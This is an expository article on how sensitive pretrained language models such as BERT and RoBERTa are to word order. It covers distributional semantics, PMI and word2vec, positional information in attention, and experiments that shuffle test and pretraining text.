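# Word-order sensitivity of pretrained language models and shuffled-text experiments

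## Word order, co-occurrence and how a transformer receives position

The sentences "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" describe different events but have the same bag of words, a record of which words a sentence contains and how often each occurs, without their order. Language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict words. During this first stage of learning, called pretraining, they could learn both which words tend to appear together and how those words are arranged. How much of what a model learns depends on word order?

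Researchers test how much language models rely on word order by shuffling words and measuring the effect on performance. Some shuffle the words of test sentences and give them to a model trained on normal text (test-time shuffling). Others shuffle the words of the training corpus (shuffled pretraining). In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) used shuffled pretraining and found that the resulting model kept most of its accuracy on standard benchmarks. They considered two explanations for why pretraining works. The model might acquire something like the grammatical analysis that older language software carried out in explicit stages, or it might acquire very good statistics about which words occur together. They favoured the second explanation. Whether their data support it depends a good deal on what "statistics" covers and on exactly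 what shuffling removes.

### The distributional hypothesis

The idea that the contexts in which a word appears indicate its meaning comes from structural linguistics. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, argued that a linguist could describe a language completely by stating where its elements occur relative to one another, without referring to history or meaning. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some environments, since "lawyer" rarely appears in sentences about having one's eyes examined. From such cases Harris concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". This is the distributional hypothesis, which computational work usually shortens to the statement that words in similar contexts have similar meanings.

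The short version of Harris's idea leaves out position. Lenci and Sahlgren write in *Distributional Semantics* that everything depends on what one means by "distribution". Harris defined the distribution of an element as the sum of its environments, and an environment as the array of other elements that occur with it, "each in a particular position". The word "bites" therefore has different environments in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". In the same paper, Harris also wrote that language is "not merely a bag of words".

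So "distributional" does not mean "order-free", although later papers often treat the two as synonyms. Sinha and colleagues use "distributional information" for whatever remains after they shuffle the text. If that information explains most of what pretraining achieves, the result supports a narrower claim than Harris's, because it concerns only the part of a word's distribution that ignores position. A clearer name for this part is co-occurrence statistics, which are counts of which words appear together in a sentence or window, regardless of order. Higher-order co-occurrence statistics cover three or more words appearing together in the same context.

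### Pointwise mutual information and word2vec

To count co-occurrences, one fixes a window of, say, two words on each side and lists every word *w* with every neighbour *c* inside the window. Let n(w, c) be the number of times a pair turns up, n(w) and n(c) the totals for the word and the neighbour, and N the number of pairs altogether. Raw counts mislead, because "the" co-occurs with nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed count with the count that chance would produce:

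PMI(w, c) = log [ n(w, c) · N / ( n(w) · n(c) ) ]

Suppose a corpus yields a million word pairs, with "dog" in 1,000 of them, "bites" in 500, and both words in 50. If the words were independent, we would expect them to occur together 0.5 times. The ratio of the actual count to the expected count is 100, so the PMI is log 100, or about 4.6. PMI is zero for independent words and negative for words that occur together less often than expected by chance.

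With a window of one or two words on each side, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contribute exactly the same co-occurrence pairs. Shuffling a longer sentence can change the pairs, because the window ignores direction but only includes nearby words, and shuffling changes which words are close together. Counting co-occurrences over whole sentences removes this remaining effect of word order.

The program word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each word a vector of numbers without building any table of counts. In its skip-gram version, training raises the dot product between the vectors of a word and a neighbour when the pair occurs in the corpus, and lowers it for *k* randomly drawn pairs (the "negative samples") per real one. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this leads. If *x* is the dot product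 for one pair and σ the logistic function, the part of the training objective that concerns the pair is

n(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · [ n(w) · n(c) / N ] · log σ(−x)

Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives eˣ = n(w, c) · N / ( k · n(w) · n(c) ), and therefore

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the example above, with five negative samples, the dot product for "dog" and "bites" would settle at 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0. If all the word vectors form one matrix and all the context vectors form another, the product of the two is the PMI matrix shifted by a constant. This equality is exact only when the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to reach its optimal value independently. With fewer dimensions, accuracy falls first on rare pairs. On English Wikipedia with k = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec was 31.4% from the optimum of its objective with 100 dimensions and 7.4% with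 1,000.

Word2vec's objective depends on the corpus only through counts of how often pairs of words occur near each other, ignoring their order. Yet its vectors capture a good deal of meaning, including some of the geometric structure that researchers also find inside large models.

### How pretrained models learn, and how researchers test them

Current language models are transformers, which consist of stacked layers that pass information between tokens, the units of a text. Most tokens are subwords. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common way to build the vocabulary, starts from characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so common words become single tokens and a rare word may be split into several.

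Masked language modelling hides some tokens of a text and trains the model to predict them from the tokens on both sides. BERT and its successor RoBERTa, the subjects of most shuffling experiments up to 2021, were trained this way. Causal language modelling trains the model to predict each token from the tokens before it. GPT-3, Llama and the chatbots built on such models are causal language models.

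Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct token, so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. The perplexities of masked and causal models are not directly comparable, because a masked model uses context on both sides of the missing token while a causal model uses only the tokens before it.

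Fine-tuning updates a pretrained model's weights by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These examples usually have normal word order, so a model pretrained on scrambled text can still learn about word order at this stage. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's representations, leaving the model's weights unchanged, to test whether some property can be read from them. A high score shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model uses it. Minimal-pair tests check whether the model gives "the keys are" a higher probability than "the keys is", which requires no extra classifier.

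### From word2vec to BERT in four steps

Sinha and colleagues included a short and deliberately breezy appendix arguing that BERT is word2vec with modifications. The starting point is the basic skip-gram formula, in which the probability of a target word *t* given a context word *w* is

p(t | w) = exp f(t, w) / Σ exp f(t′, w)

where *f* is a dot product and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The first step replaces words with subwords. A sum over every word in a large corpus is expensive (WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, has over 267,000 distinct words), and subwords cut the vocabulary to a manageable size. GPT-2's tokenizer gets by with about 50,000.

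The second step, "defenestration", removes the context window and takes the whole sentence except the target as the context C(t). The third replaces the dot product between two words with a non-linear function g(t, C(t)) of the target and the entire context, such as a stack of self-attention layers. The model can then use higher-order co-occurrence instead of only pairwise counts, because the contribution of "bank" to a prediction can depend on whether "river" is also in the sentence. The last step adds data and computing power, which, according to the appendix, gives BERT.

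None of the four steps adds information about position, and the appendix writes C(t) as a set of words, which has no order. Following the steps exactly would produce a powerful model that treats a sentence and any scramble of it as the same training example, so pretraining it on shuffled sentences would not hurt its performance. The real BERT also adds a position embedding to each token's input, a vector that encodes where the token is in the sequence. BERT does resemble word2vec, but the argument cannot be used to determine how much word order contributes, because it omits the component that gives BERT information about order.

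### Why attention needs position, and what a causal mask changes

Self-attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information, has no built-in notion of sequence. Write the input as a matrix X with one row per token. Three learned matrices turn X into queries Q, keys K and values V, and the output is

softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) · V

where *d* is the length of a key vector. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one, so each token's output is a weighted average of values.

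Reordering the tokens replaces X with PX, where P is a permutation matrix. Queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV. The score matrix S becomes PSPᵀ, which has the same numbers with rows and columns rearranged. Because the softmax works row by row, the weight matrix A becomes PAPᵀ, and the output is PAPᵀ · PV. PᵀP is the identity, so this equals P · AV, which is the old output with its rows reordered. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives this proof and calls the property permutation equivariance. The other parts of a transformer layer treat each row separately, so a stack of layers has the same property. A masked model without position information therefore makes the same prediction for the gap in "dog bites ___" as for the gap in "bites dog ___".

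*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes attention as an operation on a set whose elements each pair a word's features with a position. "Dog bites man" becomes {(dog, 1), (bites, 2), (man, 3)}, and "man bites dog" becomes {(man, 1), (bites, 2), (dog, 3)}. These sets are different, so the network can treat the two sentences differently.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained masked language models with the RoBERTa-large architecture, with and without position information. Validation perplexity was 4.06 with learned position embeddings and 147.18 without them. They describe the training without position information as a failure, so the second figure is a poor estimate of the best an order-free predictor could do. Still, the 36-fold gap makes it hard to argue that masked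 prediction relies on no order information. The debate over shuffling is mostly about how much of this order-dependent skill matters for later tasks.

Causal models behaved differently in the same study. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, reached a perplexity of 13.10 without position embeddings and 13.05 with learned ones. Causal models differ because their mask blocks attention from each token to later tokens. The mask adds minus infinity to every score above the diagonal before the softmax. A permutation rearranges the scores but not the mask, so P no longer factors out. For example, the token "man" attends to all three words in "dog bites man" but only to itself in "man bites dog".

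In a causal model without position embeddings, the order of earlier tokens can affect the last token's representation only from the second layer on. In the sequences A B C and B A C, C attends to the same three tokens in the first layer and gets the same output. But A attends only to itself in the first sequence and to both B and itself in the second, so its representation differs, and this difference reaches C in the second layer. Haviv and colleagues found a matching pattern with a probe, a two-layer network trained to predict each token's position (0 to 1023) from its representation. The probe did no better than chance at the bottom of the network, did clearly better within four layers, and by the middle layers did about as well as on a model with learned position embeddings. They conjecture that the model in effect counts a token's predecessors. The model also uses this position information,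 since its average loss on a randomly chosen target rose from about 4 to about 11 when they shuffled the tokens before it.

Most open-weight models now use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position rather than adding a vector to the input. The score between two tokens then depends on position only through the distance between them. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) nevertheless found traces of absolute position in the attention patterns of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They attribute part of these traces to the causal mask, which gives the softmax denominator one more term for each step further into the text. For the first five tokens, where the effect is strongest, they estimate the mask's share at 80% in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral,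 assuming, as an approximation, that the sources add up. The rest comes from position-dependent content in the representations.

Deleting the position embeddings makes a masked model insensitive to word order, but a causal model keeps much of its sensitivity. Scrambling the text hides the original order from both, but it is a different intervention because a model trained on scrambled text still receives correct positions for its tokens. Those positions don't indicate where the words originally stood.

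### Kinds of shuffle

The sentence "my old dog bit the man last Tuesday" has eight different words. A word-level shuffle permutes single words and might produce "the Tuesday my man old last bit dog". Sinha and colleagues also required that no word stay in its original place, which 14,833 of the 40,320 possible arrangements satisfy. This rule still allows words that were neighbours to end up side by side again. In a uniformly random permutation of N words, the average number of original neighbouring pairs that stay together in order is (N − 1)/N, a little under one per sentence.

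An n-gram shuffle keeps runs of *n* adjacent words together and permutes the runs. With runs of two, the example could become "dog bit last Tuesday my old the man", which still shows who did the biting. Sinha and colleagues chose the runs' starting points at random, so some words are moved singly: a six-word sentence with runs of four yields one run and two single words. A local-window shuffle scrambles the words inside short stretches and leaves the stretches in order. With windows of four, it might give "dog my bit old man Tuesday the last". No neighbouring pair survives in its original order, but no word has moved more than two places, and "dog" still comes before "man".

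A shuffle can also be either deterministic or random. A deterministic shuffle applies one fixed permutation to all sentences of a given length. If the eight-word rule is "fifth, eighth, first, sixth, second, seventh, fourth, third", the example again becomes "the Tuesday my man old last bit dog", and "her young cat chased a bird yesterday morning" becomes "a morning her bird young yesterday chased cat". Anyone who works out the rule can undo it. A random shuffle draws a new permutation for every sentence, so there is no such rule to find, although any single output looks the same. The two are easy to mix up in practice. Sinha and colleagues used the same random seed for every sentence, which can give all sentences of one length the same permutation. They had to train a control with varied seeds to check that this had not driven their results, and most scores barely changed.

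Some shuffles extend beyond the sentence. A whole-context shuffle mixes all the words in a model's input, up to 512 tokens in the version that Sinha and colleagues tried. If the next sentence is "Police took the animal to a shelter nearby", the text might become "took last a my shelter the bit Tuesday nearby dog the Police old to man animal". Words from the same passage stay together but are no longer grouped by sentence. A corpus-level shuffle goes furthest, drawing words from the entire corpus in proportion to their frequency. The example then has no scrambled counterpart and is replaced by something like "of was station the in and later the". In the 2021 experiments, only named entities were kept whole in this shuffle.

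| Shuffle | Word frequency | Sentence membership | Adjacency | Recoverable by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | kept | kept | by chance | only if deterministic |
| n-gram | kept | kept | kept inside each run | only if deterministic |
| Local window | kept | kept | by chance, but words stay near | only if deterministic |
| Deterministic (single words) | kept | kept | whatever the fixed permutation keeps | yes |
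| Random (single words) | kept | kept | by chance | no |
| Whole-context | kept | lost | by chance, rarely | only if deterministic |
| Corpus-level | kept approximately | lost | by chance | no, since no original exists |

A "no" in the last column does not rule out guessing the original order. Most readers could reassemble the example from its eight words because dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs, and a model with good co-occurrence statistics might do the same. Sinha and colleagues reply that such a model would recover the most likely order, whereas syntax concerns the actual one. Given "bites", "dog" and "man", it would always write "dog bites man", even when the original sentence was "man bites dog".

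## Fine-tuned models tested on shuffled sentences

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tested models on standard benchmarks with the words shuffled at test time. Most of the models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned to choose between two or three labels. Most of the tasks came from GLUE, a collection of nine English tests on which RoBERTa had overtaken the human baseline in 2019. On most of the tasks, shuffling lowered scores much less than would be expected if a high GLUE score required understanding sentences.

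In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a variant of BERT) on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers each. They kept only examples that the model had classified correctly, balanced the two answers so that guessing would score 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence per example. In tasks with two texts, they left the other text intact. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were still correct, averaged over the three models.

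| Task | Question | Single words shuffled | Runs of three words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE | Does the hypothesis follow from the text? | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| QQP | Do the two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | Do the two sentences mean the same? | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
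| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

On the tasks other than CoLA, the models kept 75% to 90% of their correct predictions after the words were shuffled. Random guessing would get 50% right, so Pham and colleagues also computed a sensitivity score, (100 − p)/50, where *p* is the percentage still correct. A score of 0 means that shuffling changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that accuracy fell to chance. RTE scores 0.49 and QNLI 0.21. The test set included only examples the models had originally classified correctly, so these percentages are not overall accuracies. When the researchers converted them, they found that the models could predict at least 65% of the true labels on these five tasks with one sentence scrambled.

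Accuracy on CoLA fell to 50.7% because the models labelled nearly every shuffled sentence unacceptable, which was correct only for the half of the examples that had been unacceptable before shuffling. So when fine-tuned to judge grammar, the same pretrained models could detect scrambled text almost every time.

The noun swaps are harder to interpret. Swapping two nouns in a film review rarely makes it less favourable, so the 97.8% on SST-2 is unsurprising. The swap should matter more on QQP. "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" is not a duplicate of any sensible question, yet 86.9% of the QQP predictions stayed correct after such swaps.

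To find out what the models used instead of order, Pham and colleagues applied LIME, a method that estimates each word's contribution to a prediction by hiding words and measuring how the prediction changes. On four of the six tasks, a word's contribution hardly changed when the words around it moved. In sentiment analysis, the polarity of a single salient word predicted the sentence's label at least 60% of the time. In the tasks with two texts, some attention heads matched similar words across the texts regardless of their positions.

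### One correct answer in a hundred

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) studied only natural language inference, the task of determining whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They trained RoBERTa-large, BART-large, DistilBERT and three older recurrent and convolutional networks on MNLI, a large English dataset for the task. They then made 100 permutations of each test example, scrambling both the premise and the hypothesis so that no word stayed in its original place.

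In the best-known result, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one of 100 permutations for 98.7% of MNLI examples. That is higher than its 90.6% accuracy on the normal examples, but getting at least one of 100 right is very easy. A program that picked one of the three labels at random for each permutation would score practically 100% on this measure, since its chance of missing all 100 is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

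A real model's 100 predictions for an example are not independent, however, because all the permutations contain the same words. A model that ignores word order gives them all the same label, so it has only one chance of being right. The dependence shows in an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled examples. Its accuracy on normal MNLI examples stayed at about 91%, but the share of examples with at least one correctly labeled permutation fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. If a maximally uncertain model guessed independently, that share would be close to 100%. A model that assigns a single label to every scrambled example in a balanced dataset scores one third. Two models that are equally unable to classify scrambled sentences can therefore score 33% or nearly 100%, depending on how much their guesses vary.

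The averages over permutations are more informative. Among the MNLI examples that RoBERTa had originally classified correctly, 70.7% of the permutations received the correct label. Among those it had originally misclassified but got right in at least one permutation, the figure was 38.3%, a little above chance. These figures imply an average accuracy of about 67% on scrambled MNLI, well above the 33% expected from random guessing but some 23 points below the score on normal text. On the first part of ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset, RoBERTa had at least one correct permutation for 89.7% of the examples, but its average accuracy over permutations works out to no better than a third.

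A pure bag-of-words classifier would correctly label every permutation of the examples it originally got right and no permutation of the others. No model behaved this way, but InferSent, an older recurrent network, came closer than RoBERTa, correctly labeling 84.2% of the permutations of examples it had originally got right. RoBERTa, the stronger model, was thus more sensitive to word order. Results for Chinese were similar. On the OCNLI dataset, RoBERTa-large scored 78.4% on normal text and correctly labeled at least one permutation for 98.8% of examples. For the examples it had originally got right, it correctly labeled an average of 72.6% of permutations.

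Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 scrambled pairs to two human experts, who labelled 58.1% and 37.8% of them correctly. The researchers concluded that the models' behaviour is not humanlike. The comparison favours RoBERTa, though, because they used only permutations that it had labelled correctly, which fixed its score at 100%.

### High confidence on meaningless input

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested whether models show any sign that their input has stopped making sense. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on five datasets and shuffled the test sentences so that no original pair of neighbouring words remained. In tasks with two input texts, they shuffled only one. Crowd workers judged 94.2% of the shuffled sentences meaningless, compared with 7.8% of the normal ones. The model gave the same label as before shuffling for 79.4% of the examples in MNLI,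 81.1% in SNLI (another inference dataset), 88.4% in QQP, 80.4% in MRPC and 84.8% in SST-2. Sorting the words alphabetically produced nearly the same figures.

Gupta and colleagues argued that a reliable model would pick a label for damaged text at random and give it a low probability. But across all the ways they damaged the text, the average probability RoBERTa gave its chosen label ranged from 92.5% on SNLI to 99.1% on SST-2. On normal text, the average was above 98% for every dataset.

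This is good evidence that the model's confidence does not reliably indicate whether its input is valid, but weaker evidence about word order. A classifier must divide all of its probability among its labels, none of which means "not a sentence", and ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise confidence on scrambled text. RoBERTa also kept 82.5% of its predicted SST-2 labels when Gupta and colleagues deleted the less important half of the words, which removes much more than word order.

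Training can correct this behaviour. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained to recognise invalid inputs could reject them without losing accuracy on valid ones. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes a similar technique that made models much more sensitive to word order on a variety of tasks. The paper leaves open what changes inside the model and whether the position embeddings are involved.

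### Letting the model adapt to shuffled words

The experiments above fine-tuned models on normal sentences and tested them on scrambled ones, so a drop in accuracy could come from either missing information or unfamiliar input. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, reduced the effect of unfamiliar input by both fine-tuning and testing BERT and RoBERTa on shuffled words, so that only pretraining used normal order. They did this partly because copyright or privacy concerns sometimes prevent the release of a document's text but not its word counts, and they wanted to know how useful the counts would be.

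BERT's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 79.8% on MNLI, from 90.6% to 86.2% on QNLI and from 89.1% to 87.5% on QQP. RoBERTa-base lost about 6 points on MNLI, while the results in *UnNatural Language Inference* imply a 23-point loss for RoBERTa-large. The models and the shuffles differ, but the gap suggests that much of RoBERTa-large's loss came from unfamiliar input. Adapting to shuffled words did not help much on CoLA, where BERT's correlation with the true judgements dropped from 50.7 to 14.3 (100 is perfect and 0 is chance).

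Hessel and Schofield also compared these models with a classifier that averages GloVe vectors, which are word vectors derived from co-occurrence counts. On MNLI this classifier scored 56.0%, almost 24 points below BERT with shuffled words. Neither system had access to word order, so BERT's advantage must have come from how it combines the words, whether through higher-order co-occurrence, more effective fine-tuning or an ability to infer how the words fit together. A model that does well on shuffled words can therefore be far more sophisticated than a traditional bag-of-words model.

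Shuffling hurt BERT most on certain linguistic phenomena in a diagnostic set of inference examples, scored on the same kind of correlation scale. The score for double negation fell from 31.7 to −4.3, and the score for quantifiers such as "all" and "some" fell from 61.8 to 46.1. The score for predicate-argument structure, which covers who did what to whom, barely changed, from 39.2 to 39.1. One would expect word order to matter most there, so either the words alone settle many of those examples or BERT made little use of order even when it was available.

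Hessel and Schofield compared each word's vector in a normal sentence with its vector in shuffled versions, using the pretrained models before fine-tuning. The later layers were more sensitive to order, but even there a word could usually be matched across the two versions far better than chance. This test is easy to pass, because the vector for "movie" in one version only has to be closer to the vector for "movie" in the other than to the vectors for the other words.

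### Local structure and global order

Pham and colleagues found that shuffling runs of three words did less harm than shuffling single words, which suggests that neighbouring words matter more than the arrangement of the whole sentence. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tried to measure the effects of local and sentence-wide order separately in *Local Structure Matters Most*. An earlier version was titled *Demystifying Neural Language Models' Insensitivity to Word-Order*.

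Their measure of local structure, chrF-2, is the overlap in pairs of adjacent characters between the original and the altered text, with 1 meaning complete overlap. Their measure of global order, the Index Displacement Count (IDC), is the average distance that characters have moved as a fraction of the text's length. For a text of *k* characters, with p(j) and p′(j) the positions of character *j* before and after,

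IDC = (1/k²) · Σ |p′(j) − p(j)|

IDC ranges from 0 to 0.5, the value for a text written backwards. Shuffling the words of "The scholar is typesetting." into "scholar typesetting is The." gives a chrF-2 of 0.92 and an IDC of 0.29. Flipping neighbouring letters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." gives a chrF-2 of 0.32 and an IDC of 0.04, because this disrupts local structure heavily but moves almost no characters far.

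Clouâtre and colleagues tested pretrained transformers, as well as recurrent and convolutional networks, on 50 versions of GLUE: the unaltered text and versions with such changes made to words, subwords or characters. The average GLUE score correlated strongly with chrF-2 and only weakly with IDC. For instance, shuffling all the subwords of a text lowered scores about as much as swapping 10% of the characters with their neighbours, although the subword shuffle moves characters much further. The pattern also held for models that read single characters, so the unfamiliar tokens that scrambled letters produce can't fully explain it.

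These results provide less evidence about local *word* order than the paper's title suggests. Most adjacent character pairs lie inside words, so chrF-2 stays high even when the words are completely shuffled, and a low value mainly indicates that the words themselves are broken. Clouâtre and colleagues similarly concluded that models need enough structure to form words, but that many GLUE tasks require only information about which words or subwords are present.

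*UnNatural Language Inference* tests the order of whole words more directly. Scrambled sentences that happened to keep more neighbouring pairs of words were more likely to receive the correct label, but transformers still correctly labelled 66% of the permutations that kept the fewest pairs.

Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages*, repeated the analysis with multilingual models on eight tasks and over 120 languages, though most of the languages were covered only by a single sentence-retrieval task. The overall pattern held but was weaker for text in Chinese characters, probably because a single character often has a meaning of its own, which shuffling can't break up. The exception among the tasks was PAWS-X, in which models judge whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. On this task, moving words hurt performance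 even when their immediate surroundings stayed intact.

### Predicting the exact word in five languages

Choosing one of two or three labels demands little of a language model. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026) instead uses the task on which masked models are pretrained. The researchers hid one content word (a noun, verb, adjective or adverb) in each of about 300 sentences per language and tested whether two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, could recover the exact word without fine-tuning. The full shuffle permuted all the words. A milder shuffle permuted only the content words, leaving words such as "the" and "of" in place. The head swap exchanged grammatical heads with one of their dependents, such as a verb with its subject. The table shows the percentage of hidden words that each model recovered.

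| Language | Model | Normal order | Full shuffle | Content words shuffled | Head swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | mBERT | 21.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 | 6.0 |
| English | XLM-R | 30.3 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 7.9 |
| German | mBERT | 14.3 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| German | XLM-R | 33.8 | 1.3 | 19.5 | 16.8 |
| Spanish | mBERT | 25.1 | 1.3 | 14.3 | 6.3 |
| Spanish | XLM-R | 33.8 | 1.3 | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Russian | mBERT | 27.6 | 0.8 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
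| Russian | XLM-R | 29.3 | 1.3 | 14.7 | 7.8 |
| Chinese | mBERT | 44.3 | 2.3 | 22.3 | 13.3 |
| Chinese | XLM-R | 32.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 |

The full shuffle removed between 91% and 98% of the accuracy in every language. Accuracy reached at most 6.7% even when the hidden word only had to be among the model's five best candidates. Russian held up no better than the other languages, even though its case endings mark who does what to whom and its word order is relatively free. The endings did matter on normal text. When the researchers replaced every word with its dictionary form, XLM-R's accuracy fell from 29.3% to 12.6% in Russian but stayed about the same in Chinese, where words hardly inflect.

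Feldman and colleagues suggest that the head swap hurt English more than German because English has a fixed word order and few inflectional endings. The swap also moved more of the words in English (46%, against 34% in German), which may explain part of the difference. They also note that their shuffles make sentences ungrammatical as well as disordered, and that results for models without fine-tuning may not predict performance on downstream tasks.

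These figures are not directly comparable with GLUE scores, but they limit what one can conclude from GLUE. Models of the same general type can assign most sentences the same label after shuffling, yet lose nearly all their ability to predict a missing word in a shuffled sentence. Predicting the exact word requires information that choosing a label often does not.

### Three explanations for unchanged predictions

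A model may make the same prediction after a sentence is shuffled because the task needs only keywords, because the model ignores word order, or because it infers the likely order from the words. Only the second explanation would mean that the model is insensitive to word order in general. If keywords are enough, the result is mainly evidence about the benchmark. If the model infers the order, it is using what it learned about normal sentences in training.

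Keywords explain much of why fine-tuned models still do well on shuffled sentences. A review containing "thrilling" is probably positive wherever the word appears. Hessel and Schofield's models did well on most of GLUE even though they received no word-order information during fine-tuning or testing. In their later paper on shuffled pretraining, Sinha and colleagues likewise interpret the test-time studies as evidence that the tasks probably don't require much complex information about word order.

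Taken literally, the claim that the models ignore word order is false. A classifier that ignored order would give every permutation of a sentence the same label, but RoBERTa changed its label on about 29% of the permutations of MNLI examples that it had originally classified correctly. The results on CoLA and masked-word prediction also suggest that the models use order. When Clouâtre and colleagues set the position embeddings to zero, the score of a transformer without pretraining changed by only about 2 points, but the pretrained model did much worse. It is still plausible that fine-tuned models make little use of order when their training examples rarely require it.

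It is harder to test whether models infer the likely order. Sinha and colleagues recorded which parts of speech usually appear near each word in the MNLI training data, then checked how closely scrambled sentences matched those patterns. Transformers were more likely to give the correct label when the match was close, but the older networks were not. Transformers may partly reconstruct a sentence from what they learned in training about each word's usual neighbours, though the correlation alone doesn't establish this.

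Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, measured how recoverable the original order is. They trained T5, a model that turns one text into another, to restore scrambled Wikipedia sentences. For a sentence *s* and its scramble *t* they then computed

PMI(s, t) = log₂ [ q(s | t) / p(s) ]

where q is the probability that the trained model gives the original sentence after seeing the scramble, and p is the sentence's probability under ordinary T5. This is the pointwise mutual information used earlier for pairs of words, applied to a sentence and its scramble. The reordering model restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one arrangement makes sense. With sentences like "Sam beats John" it managed 50.6%, because "John beats Sam" is equally likely. Experiments on grammatical roles rely on sentences of this second kind.

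Chen and colleagues then tested RoBERTa on seven tasks, using only examples it had classified correctly in normal order. On SST-2 and MRPC, predictions were about equally consistent whether or not the original order was recoverable, as would be expected if keywords are enough. Consistency rose steeply with recoverability on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two alternatives. On RTE, consistency was close to random for the sentences hardest to restore. Chen and colleagues call the estimated average effect across all tasks (1.87) significant, but its interval ran from −0.09 to 3.67, so the average effect could be zero.

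Even when the original order can be recovered from the shuffled words, RoBERTa may not be recovering it. If only one arrangement of the words makes sense, the words themselves determine most of the meaning, and a model could predict the right label directly from them. The differences between tasks therefore suggest that some tasks need more than keywords, but they are weaker evidence that RoBERTa reorders sentences internally. All these models had also read normal text during pretraining, so any of them could have used what it learned about word order to interpret shuffled sentences. Ruling that out requires shuffling the pretraining text as well.

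## RoBERTa pretrained on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa models from scratch on text with the words in every sentence shuffled. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples in normal word order and compared it with a model trained on the same text in its original order.

### The ten models

All ten models have the architecture of RoBERTa-base, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. Each pretrained model was trained for 100,000 updates on 16 GB of books and English Wikipedia, which took up to three days on 64 GPUs. The researchers trained their own natural-order model on this corpus for a fair comparison, because the released RoBERTa-base was trained on 160 GB of text for 500,000 updates. They ran each pretraining configuration with three random seeds.

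Four of the models were trained on text shuffled in n-grams of one, two, three and four words, respectively. A fifth was trained on the whole-context shuffle, which mixes words across neighbouring sentences in stretches of up to 512 tokens.

The remaining four models are controls. The researchers pretrained the unigram model on the corpus-level shuffle, which replaces the original words with random ones and keeps only word frequencies and whole names. This model therefore couldn't learn which words occur together, except within names. For the second control, they drew all words with equal probability, which removed the frequencies as well. The third had no position embeddings and was pretrained on the normal corpus. The fourth had no pretraining and started fine-tuning from random weights.

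Shuffled pretraining makes a model worse at predicting words in normal text, whatever its effect on later tasks. Sinha and colleagues tested the pretrained models on masked words in normal Wikipedia text before fine-tuning. Perplexity was lowest for the natural-order model and rose as the runs got shorter, from four words down to one. It was higher still for the unigram model and highest for the model without position embeddings.

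### How the shuffle works

The shuffling program processes one sentence at a time:

1. It splits the sentence into words and sets a random seed.
2. If the runs are to be longer than one word, it lists the places where a run of *n* words could start without overlapping a run it has already formed. It picks one at random and glues those words into a single unit. It repeats this until it can form no more runs.
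3. It shuffles the units. If any unit has landed in its original place, it shuffles again, until every unit has moved.
4. It joins the units back into a sentence.

For example, if the program uses runs of three words on "my old dog bit the man last Tuesday", it might first join "my old dog" and then "the man last". No other run of three fits, so the sentence has four units: "my old dog", "bit", "the man last" and "Tuesday". One permitted shuffle is "bit my old dog Tuesday the man last".

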